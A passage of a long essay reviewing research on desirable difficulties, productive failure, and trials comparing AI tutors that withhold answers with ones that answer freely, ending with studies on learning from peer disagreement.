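Spacing means splitting the same amount of study over several days. It makes each session harder because the student has forgotten some of the material since the last one. Researchers have suggested two reasons why spacing helps, besides the Bjorks' theory. People may pay less attention to something they have just seen, and studying it on different occasions may give them more cues for recalling it. Mawson and Kang (2025), in *The Distributed Practice Effect on Classroom Learning*, pooled 31 results from 22 reports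 on real classes, with more than 3,000 students. Spaced practice beat massed practice, where students do all the repetition at once, with an effect size of 0.54 (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.77). The effect tended to be larger when the final test came later, as one would expect if spacing slows forgetting. Mawson and Kang did not formally assess the studies' risk of bias, so the true effect could be somewhat smaller.

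Interleaving mixes different types of problem. When every problem on a worksheet needs Pythagoras' theorem, students never have to decide whether to use it, but with a mixed worksheet they do. Choosing makes them notice how the types differ, and they must also recall each method every time it comes up. In an experiment by Rohrer and Taylor, people learned to calculate the volumes of unusual solids. A week later, those who had practised on mixed problems solved 63% of new ones, compared with 20% for those who had practised one solid at a time. *Interleaved practice enhances memory and problem-solving ability in undergraduate physics* reports a larger trial, in which students did worse on interleaved homework but better on surprise tests, with effect sizes of 0.40 in one half of the course and 0.91 in the other. These are among the better results. Nemeth, Werker and colleagues, in a *Corrigendum*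 (2019) to their own study of subtraction lessons, describe the findings in mathematics as inconsistent and cite a meta-analysis that found only a small benefit overall.

Recalling material from memory strengthens the memory more than rereading does, and it also shows students what they don't know. *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* (Chen, Castro-Alonso and colleagues, 2018) cites two meta-analyses of this testing effect, which found effect sizes of 0.50 and 0.56. In *Retrieval practice enhances learning in real primary school settings*, a small experiment with 26 children, those who tested themselves got 67.7% of answers right on a later test, against 41.3% for those who reread. The same project found no benefit from spacing study sessions out over time.

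Generation means producing an answer instead of being shown it. In a simple experiment, some people fill in the missing letters of "ALC-H-L" while others read the whole word, and researchers later test how well both groups remember it. Chen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 86 studies in which generation improved memory with an average effect size of 0.40, and by more on simple tasks like this one. Bjork and Bjork tell students that "you rob yourself of a powerful learning opportunity" when you look up something you could have worked out. This is almost an argument against giving a plain, honest answer, but it applies only when the student could have worked the answer out.

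An assistant that withholds an answer relies mainly on generation and partly on testing. Spacing and interleaving concern the timing and order of practice, so an assistant could use them while still answering every question in full, for example by bringing up an old topic again days later.

### Why learners misjudge what helps them

People are bad at noticing these benefits, even in their own results. Kornell and Bjork showed participants six paintings by each of 12 artists and then asked them who had painted some new ones. Most did better with artists whose paintings they had seen mixed in with other people's (interleaving), but most also said that seeing one artist at a time (blocking) had helped them more. In later work, the Bjorks' laboratory warned participants that blocking feels deceptively easy and that 90% of people learn better from interleaving. Most participants still thought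 they had learned better from blocking.

In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019), Louis Deslauriers and four colleagues looked for the same mistake in whole lessons. They randomly split students in a Harvard physics course into two groups. One group heard a polished lecture on static equilibrium while the other had an active class on it, and the groups swapped formats for the next class, on fluids. Both formats used the same handout of about six problems. Deslauriers writes in *Are students learning as much as they think they are?* (2020) that the lecturer spent ten minutes explaining how to solve each problem. In the active class, students first tried each problem in small groups for about five minutes while the teacher walked around answering questions, and then the teacher explained the solution for five minutes. After each class, students rated how much they felt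 they had learned and took a 12-question test.

Students scored higher after the active classes but felt they had learned less. Deslauriers and colleagues got the same result when they repeated the experiment the next semester, with almost 150 students taking part overall. According to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*, students complained in interviews that the active classes felt disjointed, and worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. The researchers think students took their effort as a sign that they were learning badly.

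They may also have mistaken the lecturer's fluency for their own understanding. In *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning*, the same instructor gave a lecture either fluently or while hunched over a podium, reading from notes in a monotone. Students thought they had learned more from the fluent version, but they remembered no more of it, either immediately or a day later.

The Harvard experiment has two weaknesses as evidence that difficulty helps people learn. Students took the test at the end of each class, and by the Bjorks' standard a score that soon is a poor measure of learning. The active classes also differed from the lectures in ways besides difficulty, since students talked to each other and got help from the teacher.

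Students don't always feel they learn less from active classes. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment with 146 second-year medical students. The active sessions raised test scores by 0.27 standard deviations and the feeling of learning by 0.56. These students had already done team-based learning in their first year, and they discussed each question for only a minute or two. The Harvard students had just had 11 weeks of conventional teaching. Familiarity with active learning could explain much of the difference. Deslauriers told the Harvard Gazette, in *Lessons in learning*, that overall course evaluations went up in all the Harvard courses his team had converted to active learning.

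Preference training relies on similar immediate judgments. If the Harvard students had been rating assistants, they would probably have trained them to lecture.

### Failing before the lesson

Manu Kapur, a learning scientist at ETH Zurich, has a method he calls productive failure, in which students work on a problem they almost certainly can't solve before the teacher explains the concept behind it.

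*Productive Failure* (Kapur and Roll, 2023) describes a study of 133 students aged 14 and 15 in Singapore, none of whom had learned about standard deviation. Some classes spent 40 minutes trying to invent a formula for how consistently three footballers had scored over 20 seasons. All three players have the same average, 14 goals a season, and the same range, from 9 to 19. The most consistent player has a standard deviation of about 2.4 goals, compared with about 2.6 and 3.4 for the others. The students worked in groups, which came up with six ideas on average, but no group found the standard formula. The teacher then compared their ideas with one another and taught the correct method. In the other classes, the same teacher first explained the method with worked examples, and the students then worked on the footballer problem.

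On a test the next day, both sets of classes calculated standard deviations about equally well. The students who had failed first were better at explaining why the formula looks as it does and at applying the concept to a topic they hadn't studied. Those who had come up with more ideas also learned more, though this could mean that more able students have more ideas. Kapur assigned whole classes to each method instead of randomising individual students, so differences between the classes may account for part of the result.

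A meta-analysis that Kapur co-wrote covers 166 comparisons with more than 12,000 participants. Attempting problems before being taught how to solve them improved conceptual understanding and the ability to apply it to new problems by 0.36 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51), and did not harm procedural skill. The effect reached 0.58 where teachers closely followed the principles of productive failure. The effect was also larger from secondary school onwards than for younger children. There is little evidence outside science and mathematics, and the method worked less well for general skills that cut across subjects. Kapur and Roll advise against using it in every lesson and suggest reserving it for three to five central ideas a semester.

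It also takes a lot of preparation. Kapur and Roll say that a suitable task often needs two or three rounds of design. Students must be able to make some progress and see for themselves when an idea isn't working, and they should spend little time on arithmetic. Help during the attempt may not spoil the effect. *From problem-solving to sensemaking* (2021), a meta-analysis comparing unguided attempts with partly supported ones, found no significant difference in how much students learned from the lesson that followed.

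### When difficulty overloads a beginner

Bjork and Bjork have had to stress the word "desirable" because teachers sometimes assume that any difficulty helps people learn. In *Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice* (2020), they write that a difficulty becomes undesirable if the learner lacks the knowledge or skill to respond to it successfully. They also endorse a suggestion from research on motor skills that a difficulty should be relevant to the task, new to the learner and something the learner could eventually overcome.

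Cognitive load theory explains why beginners so often fail this condition. People can hold only a few new pieces of information in mind at once, and some material requires them to handle many together, a property Chen and colleagues call "element interactivity". Learning the word for "cat" in a foreign language involves one element, because the student doesn't need to think about any other word. Solving 2x + 5 = 3 can involve more than a dozen for a beginner, who has to keep track of the numbers, the symbols and how they relate. An expert recognises the whole equation as one familiar element.

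A beginner solving an equation alone spends most of their attention searching for the next step, which leaves little for learning the method. A worked example, a problem with its full solution written out, removes the need to search. Cognitive load theorists therefore recommend that beginners study worked examples, which are much the same as plain answers with the steps shown.

Several experiments support them. Primary school children learning to read a bus timetable did better when they studied two worked examples than when they studied one and then solved a problem. When the researchers repeated this with a test a week later, solving problems still brought no advantage. In another experiment, students learning to find faults in electrical circuits did equally well with either method at first, but those who had only studied examples did better on a delayed test. This counts seriously against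 the case for friction, because the harder method should do better on delayed tests. Other researchers compared simple and complex material directly and found that testing helped with the simple material but had no effect or did harm with the complex.

As people gain expertise, solving problems themselves becomes more useful than reading solutions. Someone who already knows how to solve the equation learns little from another solution, and the redundant explanation can even interfere with learning. They also have enough attention to spare for a harder task. Giving a hint instead of an answer could therefore help one student and hold back another who typed exactly the same question.

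Productive failure seems to contradict this, because it gives beginners a problem before teaching them how to solve it. This is partly explained by the design of Kapur's tasks, which avoid much of the overload by keeping calculation light and letting students use ideas they already have. The two lines of research also tend to measure different things. Productive failure improves understanding of why a method works, whereas the worked-example experiments mostly test whether students can carry one out. Even so, the two sides still disagree about whether beginners should start by attempting a problem or studying a worked example.

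Students who prefer the easier lesson are sometimes right. In *Comparing active teaching to hybrid lecture-based method for learning radiology basics*, students at one centre improved more from a course built partly on lectures than from a fully active one, immediately and in the medium term. They were also more satisfied with it (9.4 out of 10, against 8.0). But in Boedeker and colleagues' experiment, nearly all the benefit of the active sessions went to students in the lower half of the class, so poor grades alone don't show that a student needs an easier lesson.

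### What an assistant would have to check

An assistant would need to know whether the user wants to learn before making an answer harder to get. The people in these experiments were students, or volunteers whose task was to learn, so the results don't apply to someone who only wants a job done. Aims differ even within education. Logan McCarty, who ran the Harvard experiment with Deslauriers, also teaches a course meant to inspire students about the nature of life, where he mostly lectures.

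If the user does want to learn, the difficulty has to give them practice at what they will need to do later. *Desirable Difficulties Perspective on Learning* (2016) explains that testing helps because students practise the recall they will need. Practice needn't copy the final task exactly. In one experiment, children threw beanbags at a target they couldn't see as they threw, and those who had practised at various other distances did better than those who had practised only at the distance in the test. But making a student wait ten minutes for an explanation of standard deviation gives them no practice, and making them add up 20 squared numbers by hand mostly gives them practice at arithmetic.

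The assistant would also have to judge whether the user can succeed, or at least make useful progress. A teacher in a classroom can see who is stuck, but an assistant may have only a one-line question. It could find out what the user knows by asking them to try the first step. If they can't start, a worked example would probably help more.

Learners also need an explanation afterwards. In Singapore the teacher gave the correct method after 40 minutes, and at Harvard after five, so these studies support delaying an answer but not refusing it. Trying to recall something can help even without feedback, but a beginner who has just invented a wrong formula needs someone to show them the right one.

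Finally, the user needs enough time to benefit from the difficulty. Cramming works reasonably well for a test the next morning, though students soon forget most of what they crammed. A student might sensibly choose it the night before an exam, when an assistant that insisted on spacing out the study sessions would be no help.

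## What happens when an AI holds back the answer

Researchers have run a fair number of trials in which people learn with an AI's help and then take a test without it. Most of these trials compare people who use an AI with people who don't, which shows whether the tool helps them learn. A developer deciding how an assistant should behave needs a comparison between an AI that withholds answers and one that gives them. Fewer trials have made that comparison, and their results conflict.

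### Hints in place of solutions

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports both comparisons from a large high school in Turkey in the autumn term of 2023–24. Nearly a thousand students in about fifty mathematics classes took part in four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher went over a topic, and the students worked on practice problems, then took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. Practice and exam both counted towards grades, so students had a reason to get the practice problems right whether or not they learned from them.

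The classes differed only in the practice period. Some had their books and notes. Others had GPT Base, a chat window to GPT-4, which was OpenAI's most capable model at the time. The model was told to tutor the student and follow their requests. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but told it never to give the full solution. It had to ask for the student's work so far, offer as little information as would help, and add more if the student still struggled. Teachers also gave it the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

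One problem asked for the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. A student who asked GPT Base for the answer would usually get a worked solution. GPT Tutor would start by asking what the student knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

The table adds each version's estimated effect to the average score of the students without AI.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
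|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by almost half but cut exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, and its hints prevented the drop in exam scores, but its students did no better in the exam than students who had only a textbook.

What this result means for friction depends on which groups are compared. The students with only books faced the most friction of the three groups, since no AI gave them even a hint. A school that could keep AI out of the classroom would have had little reason to buy GPT Tutor. But a developer whose users are going to use an AI anyway would care about the gap between the two AI versions, and the version that withheld answers did better by five percentage points, or 0.18 standard deviations. The paper's 2025 journal version had a more cautious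 title, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

Bastani and colleagues think copying explains the harm from GPT Base better than its errors do, although it solved the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?" Practice scores were lower on problems where GPT Base tended to make logical errors, but scores on the matching exam problems showed no detectable extra drop. They should have dropped further if students had absorbed the faulty reasoning. Arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as logical errors did, although students who were reading the solutions should have caught more of the arithmetic errors. With GPT Tutor, students sent more messages, and over the four sessions they increasingly tried their own answers or asked for help with a step.

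Still, the trial didn't test withholding alone, because GPT Tutor had the teachers' solutions and notes as well as the instruction to hold back. A current model would rarely get a school problem wrong, so giving it the solutions would matter less today. The exam also came straight after practice, which may have made the hints look less effective, because the benefits of a desirable difficulty often show up only later.

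Students with GPT Base did not realize they had learned less than the others, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done much better on the exam than they had.

### Students who learned more from an ordinary chatbot

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), students who could use a chatbot that withheld nothing learned more than students who couldn't. In spring 2025, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR and write an essay of about 500 words. Some could use ChatGPT or any other AI. The rest could search the web and read Wikipedia. Everybody then took a short test without help. A week later, they took another test and wrote another essay, also without help. They hadn't known there would be more tests.

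On the first test, students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, they were still 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) ahead, and graders rated their new essays 0.24 standard deviations higher.

These results are less solid than the Turkish ones. The later differences fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.068 for the test). More of the students with AI than without it broke the rules on the first test, and leaving out those who admitted it reduces the gain on that test to 0.15. But nobody broke the rules on the second test, so cheating on that test can't explain the gain that remained.

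A research assistant read the students' ChatGPT conversations and sorted them by use. Among those who used it, 61% only worked with it, mostly by asking it to explain concepts. Another 9% only had it do the work, mainly by drafting the essay, and 27% did both. Compared with students without AI, those who worked with it scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on the first test and 0.24 higher a week later. Those who had it do the work scored 0.29 higher on the first test but 0.24 lower a week later. Their essays fell further, from 1.50 standard deviations above the no-AI group to 0.14 below it.

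This is a neat pattern, but 9% of the users is only about six people. The students also chose how to use ChatGPT, and someone who has it write an essay on carbon capture may not have been very interested in the subject to begin with.

Contractor and Reyes explain the pattern with a simple model. A student divides effort between research and writing. Both add to knowledge, and writing also produces the essay. An AI that explains things makes each minute of research more productive, so the student learns more and may do more research. An AI that writes the essay removes one reward for effort, because the student's own work no longer improves the essay. The average effect of an unrestricted chatbot depends on how many students use it in each way. Most students at Middlebury asked for explanations, while most in Turkey asked for answers.

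Their appendix covers 14 other trials that compared AI with no AI, all with unaided tests. The pooled average is a gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). The loss from GPT Base, also 0.19, is the largest in the set. So an assistant that gives plain answers doesn't usually leave students worse off than no assistant, though it did in the trial people most often cite in favour of withholding answers.

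### Comparing an easier AI with a harder one

Five of those 14 trials also gave some students an ordinary AI tool and others a version, or a set of instructions, meant to make them do more of the thinking. The numbers below are differences from students without AI, in standard deviations.

| Subject and students | What the second group had | Ordinary AI | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, Turkey (839) | Hints only | −0.19 | −0.01 |
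| Economics, Berlin (334) | No AI for the first ten minutes | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Programming, Munich (275) | A tutor that gives help in stages | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Esperanto, Nottingham (572) | Written advice on using ChatGPT to learn | 0.04 | −0.12 |
| Construction engineering (95) | A structured way of prompting the AI | 0.09 | 0.86 |

The second group did better in Turkey and in engineering, and worse in the other three, though only slightly in Munich. The very large gain in engineering came from the smallest trial, which taught students how to question the AI, and that needn't involve withholding anything. Contractor and Reyes give a more favourable count. Of the six experiments they found that steered learners towards using the same tool for learning, four raised later scores. But they leave out the Berlin trial, which counts most against withholding.

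*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports that trial. The researchers expected a delay to help and registered that prediction before collecting any data. University students had 25 minutes to study an excerpt from an economics textbook for a test that paid €0.25 per correct answer. One group had only the excerpt. A second could also question an AI tutor throughout, and a third could do so only after reading for ten minutes. The tutor drew its answers from the course text.

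Unrestricted access raised scores by 0.34 standard deviations, while restricted access raised them by a statistically insignificant 0.13. The difference between the two AI groups narrowly misses significance (p = 0.066), so we can't conclude that the delay did harm, but it did not produce the benefit the researchers had predicted.

There is a possible reason in the chat records. Students with unrestricted access still read the textbook for nearly six minutes on average before asking anything, and asked more as they went on. Those who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as the chat opened. Fischer and colleagues think these questions had been piling up, whereas the other group could clear up a confusion and read on. Waiting is also a crude form of withholding, because the ten-minute delay was the same for a student who understood everything and a student who got lost on the first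 page.

If surveyed, students would probably have approved of the delay. On average, they thought people should read for about 16 minutes before using the AI, which is longer than anyone had to wait. Those who had to wait enjoyed preparing for the test more than students who had only the textbook, and they were as confident about their scores as students with unrestricted access to the AI.

### Who decides when help arrives

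A trial with chess players points the other way. Stefanos Poulidis, a doctoral student at the business school INSEAD, ran it with colleagues including Osbert Bastani, who also worked on the Turkish study. According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, 216 chess club members with at least a year's training practised online at home for 12 weeks. Poulidis's *Research platform overview* explains that they played a chess program set to their own level. The app picked out critical positions that had a best move to find and automatically gave everyone tips about them. One group could also ask to see the best move.

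Players who got only the automatic tips improved by 64%, while those who could also ask for help improved by 30%, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?*. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports that players in the second group were fully aware of relying on the AI too much but used it more and more.

This is the most worrying result so far for friction on request. The players had joined a chess club and presumably wanted to improve, but they still asked for the move. However, the second group had more help as well as more control over it, so we can't separate the effects of the two. Neither group practised without AI, so we also can't tell whether the automatic tips were better than ordinary practice.

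It also doesn't show what the players would have chosen in advance. A player who knows they ask for too many moves might gladly turn that button off for the season, much as a student might decide on Sunday to block answers for the week ahead. The arrangement that failed here required players to choose again at every difficult position.

### Tutors that ask questions

Several trials have compared an AI that withholds answers with other kinds of teaching. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM team at Google and the learning platform Eedi, 2025) describes one with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. When pupils got the first question in a mathematics unit wrong, they received either a pre-written hint or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person or LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching and instructed to ask questions that would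 lead pupils to find their own mistake.

After a session with LearnLM, pupils solved the first problem on the next topic 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after a session with a human tutor and 56.2% after a pre-written hint. LearnLM's advantage over pre-written hints is much more certain than its advantage over human tutors, where the 95% interval runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better.

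But human tutors read every message from LearnLM before it went out and could edit or replace it. They sent 76.4% of the messages with no more than a character or two changed. The most common reason for editing, behind 44.3% of the edits, was pacing, because the questions had begun to exasperate the pupil. One tutor described LearnLM trying to dig deeper after a pupil had found the answer, and the pupil's response: "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" So the trial tested an AI's questioning together with a tutor who knew when to stop it, and the tutor's judgment may well have contributed to the result.

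A later trial by the same team, which Contractor and Reyes include in their comparison, tested Gemini's Guided Learning, a study mode that students can already turn on. For eight weeks, 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone either continued with normal teaching without AI or used Guided Learning in half of their weekly lessons. On an unaided test at the end, the classes that used Guided Learning scored 0.26 standard deviations higher.

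An AI tutor for Harvard physics students also did well. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* reports that its developer, Gregory Kestin, told it to give away only one step at a time, encourage students to try each step first, and keep to a few sentences so as not to overload them. He compared it with active teaching in class, which is harder to beat than a lecture or a textbook.

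Together these trials are good evidence that an AI can teach while withholding answers. They are much weaker evidence that the withholding causes the learning, because none of them included the same AI answering freely. The pupils who used LearnLM might have learned as much from a clear explanation of their mistake.

### When the student stays stuck

Average results also don't show what happens to students whom the questions don't help. Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses*, followed 1,260 sessions in which chemistry students at an American university planned solutions to problems with an AI tutor. The tutor was instructed to ask questions one at a time from a scripted sequence, give increasingly specific hints after wrong answers, and never solve the problem. The researchers counted a student as stuck if they gave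 a wrong or incomplete answer, answered with obvious doubt, or asked for help. They counted the student as recovered if the student's next message was completely correct.

Students became less likely to recover the longer they were stuck. The recovery rate was 40% after the first message showing trouble, 26% after the third in a row, and 19% from the sixth onwards. The tutor's scripted questions helped mainly at the start. When the tutor replied to the first sign of trouble with one of these questions, the estimated chance of recovery was 51%, compared with 31% when it didn't. By the fourth message, this advantage had shrunk from 20 percentage points to 3, while the advantage of addressing the student's error directly had grown from 5 points to 12.

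When a scripted question failed, the tutor often asked another, and students then recovered 28% of the time. They recovered 40% of the time when it addressed their error instead. In a fifth of all sessions, the student left before reaching the calculation. In most of these sessions, the tutor had kept asking which concepts were relevant after the student couldn't say.

This fits the research on beginners, who often lack the knowledge that a question is meant to draw out. But the data are observational. Students who are still stuck after four messages probably have a harder problem or know less than those who recovered after one, which could change how well any reply works. A student who gets the next message right also hasn't necessarily learned anything lasting. Supplying the solution made no clear difference to recovery, but more specific help seemed to improve it.

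Ahtisham and colleagues then took 150 moments when students had been stuck and generated new replies from two simpler tutors. One, instructed only to act as a tutor, gave a direct answer about half the time. The other, also instructed to guide students instead of giving them the answer, asked a question every time and never offered even a partial answer.

One student had to say how the atomic mass of a cobalt sample, a mixture of two isotopes, related to the masses of the isotopes, and guessed that it was greater than both. The tutor with the simple ban on answers told the student to test that idea and asked two further questions, without saying what was wrong. The original tutor also withheld the solution, but explained that the sample's mass was a weighted average and so had to lie between the masses of the two isotopes, then asked how the student could use this.

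### Why the results conflict

One possible explanation is that friction works when people have chosen it. This fits the intuition behind study modes, but these trials hardly test it, because nobody randomly assigned learners to choose a restriction or to have the same restriction imposed on them. Letting learners control their use of help went well for students in Berlin and badly for chess players. Some people may handle that freedom better than others. In Berlin, the gains from AI were concentrated among students who cared less about avoiding boredom, and seemed larger among those who put off work less, although Fischer and colleagues consider these subgroup results only suggestive.

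How students use the time they save explains more. Students at Middlebury and in Berlin had a fixed study period and little else to do in it, so a faster explanation left more time for the rest of the material. At home, a student who finishes early can stop studying. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary school students in which the exam losses from AI were concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who took as long as students without AI scored just as well.

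Time may also explain the less encouraging result of a memory trial. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui randomly assigned 120 undergraduates to study with or without ChatGPT. Dolan (2026) reports in *ChatGPT acts as a cognitive crutch that weakens memory* that those who used it remembered less weeks later, though such tools can speed up learning at first. But time can't be the only explanation, because the Turkish sessions also had a fixed length and GPT Base still did harm.

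The type of task may also explain why results differ. In Turkey and in the chess trial, the AI could give learners what they were supposed to practise producing, a solution or a move. In Berlin and at Middlebury, students were trying to understand a new subject, and an explanation of it was part of what they had come to learn. But the type of task doesn't easily explain the mixed results within programming. Contractor and Reyes report that Shen and Tamkin, in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), found that developers who learned an unfamiliar programming library with AI scored substantially worse on a later test without it. In the Munich trial, programming students with ChatGPT did about as well as those without. In two small German experiments, students learning Python with ChatGPT scored 0.25 and 0.42 standard deviations higher, although neither gain was significant on its own. *Exploring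 the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis of trials in universities, also found no significant difference between types of learning task, academic disciplines or lengths of trial. But its categories are broad and could hide a difference between practising a solution and reading about a topic.

The remaining explanation, how people use the AI, fits more of the results than any of the others. Programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study who asked the AI to explain the code it had written did better than those who handed over the work or kept asking it to fix errors. The split between explaining and drafting at Middlebury looks similar, as does the copying in Turkey. But most of this evidence compares people who chose different uses, and keen students probably ask for more explanations. The Nottingham trial is another reason for caution, because written advice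 made students paste in fewer questions, as intended, but did not raise their exam scores.

If how people use an assistant matters most, withholding answers should help when it stops them from copying, and do nothing or get in the way when they would have asked for an explanation anyway. The ten-minute wait in Berlin blocked both copying and asking for explanations. An assistant could be more selective by holding back the equation of the line in a practice problem while explaining slopes as fully and as often as the student likes. GPT Tutor came fairly close to this, but its instructions also barred it from discussing anything beyond the problem, so a student who wondered why parallel lines have equal slopes might have had to ask somebody else.

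## What people learn from disagreeing with one another

Most of those trials concerned schoolwork, where an assistant can know the right answer and hold it back. A quarrel over something like rent has no set answer to withhold. Perry's argument for friction depends on a different claim, that people gain judgment and social skill from conflict with other people. Psychologists have good evidence that disagreement can help people think about a problem, but less evidence that it makes them better at getting on with one another.

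### Arguing with an equal

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought that children could learn things from arguing with each other that they were unlikely to learn from adults. When an adult contradicts a child, the child often defers to the adult's authority. Another child has no such authority, so both children are freer to think about the problem.

In the 1970s, Willem Doise, Gabriel Mugny and Anne-Nelly Perret-Clermont began to study what they called socio-cognitive conflict in Geneva, in which two people have incompatible views of a problem and need an answer that both can accept. *Socio-cognitive conflict* (Perret-Clermont, 2022) describes two of the tasks. In one, children had to share out juice fairly. Young children tend to think that a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, so they argued over who had got more. In the other, children rebuilt a model village together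 while sitting at different places around it, so each saw the houses from a different side.

The researchers first tested each child alone. They then paired children who didn't know each other, so that neither had a reputation for being clever. The children in each pair had given different answers, but not so different that they couldn't follow each other. In some studies they spent only 8 to 15 minutes together. The researchers usually tested each child alone again about a week later and once more after a month.

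Children who had worked through a disagreement often reasoned at a more advanced level on later tests, and Perret-Clermont found that what they had learned extended to other tasks. Even the more advanced child in a pair was likely to improve, which copying can't explain. Two children who were both wrong could also improve, as long as they were wrong in different ways. Doise and Mugny found that pairs of children with opposing viewpoints made more progress than single children who experienced both viewpoints themselves.

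This is encouraging for assistants that challenge their users, because it suggests that a challenge can help even when the challenger doesn't know the answer. An assistant doesn't need to know why the flatmate hasn't paid to make the tenant think about it. But the last comparison suggests that reading both sides may do less than having to deal with someone who holds the opposing view.

The Geneva researchers also designed their experiments to make a good outcome likely, with a friendly atmosphere and a shared goal. Perret-Clermont stresses that putting children together and giving them a task isn't enough. The child's partner doesn't have to be an equal, since an adult can have the same effect by gently contradicting the child while keeping the child's attention on the problem. An assistant is neither an equal nor an authority in the ordinary sense, but a user who assumes that a computer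 must be objective may simply comply with it, as a child might with an adult.

### When a disagreement turns into a contest

According to Perret-Clermont, children who disagree may care less about solving the problem than about being polite, protecting a friendship, saving face or winning what they take to be a game. If one child insists until the other gives up, the argument ends without either child having to make sense of the other's view.

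This may explain an awkward result from William Damon and Melanie Killen, who studied how children's moral reasoning changed when they talked with their peers. The more conflict a conversation contained, the less progress the children made. However, Damon and Killen had counted acts of rejection as conflict. Darnon, Doll and Butera (2007), in *Dealing with a disagreeing partner*, suggest that these acts had more to do with the children's relationship than with their ideas. They also cite research in which people who received threatening criticism became more likely to compete with or avoid the critic, and less likely to collaborate. Quarrels that end in coercion or withdrawal therefore seem to teach people much less than those that end in negotiation.

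Darnon and colleagues call a disagreement epistemic when people are trying to work out what is true, and relational when they are defending their own competence. Their experiment is useful here because it closely resembled a conversation with a chatbot. Thirty-four French psychology students read a text about how people sort others into groups, then answered questions about it on a computer. They thought another student was replying, but the computer was sending four prerecorded messages, three that disagreed with them and one that agreed.

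One question was whether an experiment on judging lines was also relevant to stereotypes. Half the students received a message saying that their partner found this connection "weird." The other half read, "Excuse me but lines and social stereotypes have definitely nothing in common." Both messages made the same objection, but the second implied that it was foolish to see a connection.

Students replied about equally often to both kinds of message. Those who got the milder version left open which answer was right in 26% of their replies, compared with 6% for the others, and expressed doubt about their own answer in 30%, compared with 4%. They also scored higher on a short test of the disputed points, averaging 2.15 out of 3 compared with 1.49, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Since nobody had a partner who agreed throughout, the experiment can't show whether polite disagreement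 is better than agreement.

The more disagreement students perceived, the worse they rated their relationship with their partner, and polite wording made no clear difference to this. In other experiments that Darnon and colleagues cite, conflict helped students learn when the researchers emphasised the goal of understanding the material, but not when they emphasised showing ability. Students could also learn from an expert who disagreed with them, but if the expert made them feel incompetent, they went along with the expert's answer without learning much.

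An assistant that objects to an angry message should therefore address the message without commenting on the user's character. This counts against the personal antagonism that Cai and colleagues were willing to consider, at least as a way to improve someone's reasoning.

In an earlier version of the experiment, epistemic conflict produced more learning only when the two partners had different information. This suggests that arguing with the flatmate is better than arguing with the assistant, because the flatmate knows why he hasn't paid.

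### Arguing both sides in class

David and Roger Johnson, education researchers at the University of Minnesota, developed a classroom method called constructive controversy to keep disagreements epistemic. *Constructive Controversy* (Johnson, Johnson and Smith, 2000) illustrates it with the question of whether civil disobedience is constructive or destructive in a democracy. A teacher divides four students into two pairs and assigns each pair a side. The pairs research and present their cases, then try to refute each other. Next they swap sides, and each pair makes the best case it can for the position it just attacked. Finally, all four drop their roles and write a joint report on what they now think. Each student also takes a test alone.

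In the Johnsons' meta-analysis, students who argued both sides and then had to reach agreement achieved more than students taught in other ways. The effect size was 0.87 compared with students who worked alone, 0.68 compared with groups that avoided disagreement and compromised quickly, and 0.40 compared with students who held a debate in which a judge picked the winner. Debaters also argue forcefully for assigned positions, so conflict alone can't explain the advantage over them. Swapping sides and having to agree at the end may explain it.

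These are large effects, and the people who calculated them also developed the method. The results of their individual experiments vary. *Can conflict be constructive?* (1981) reports that controversy led to higher achievement among sixth-grade pupils than either agreement-seeking or individual study. But in *Effects of controversy on learning in cooperative groups*, Smith, Johnson and Johnson found about the same achievement with and without controversy when 36 engineering students spent five days on hazardous waste and five on energy. They took this as a sign that controversy does no harm, but they also found no measurable benefit.

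Constructive controversy may suit people who would rather not argue. Vollmer, Gockel and Manser (2025), in *Applying constructive controversy*, had 116 students argue about whether a company should trust employees to manage their own hours or make them use time clocks. Students who usually avoided conflict reported learning an especially large amount from the exercise. But the study didn't compare the method with any other, and people are poor judges of how much they have learned.

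Students in these classes produce the arguments themselves, whereas an assistant that tells the tenant what the flatmate might say does that work for them. An assistant that followed the Johnsons' method more closely would ask the tenant to write the flatmate's reply, as persuasively as possible, before returning to their own message. That is much more work than reading a question, and someone who only wanted a draft would probably resent it.

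### Conflict at work

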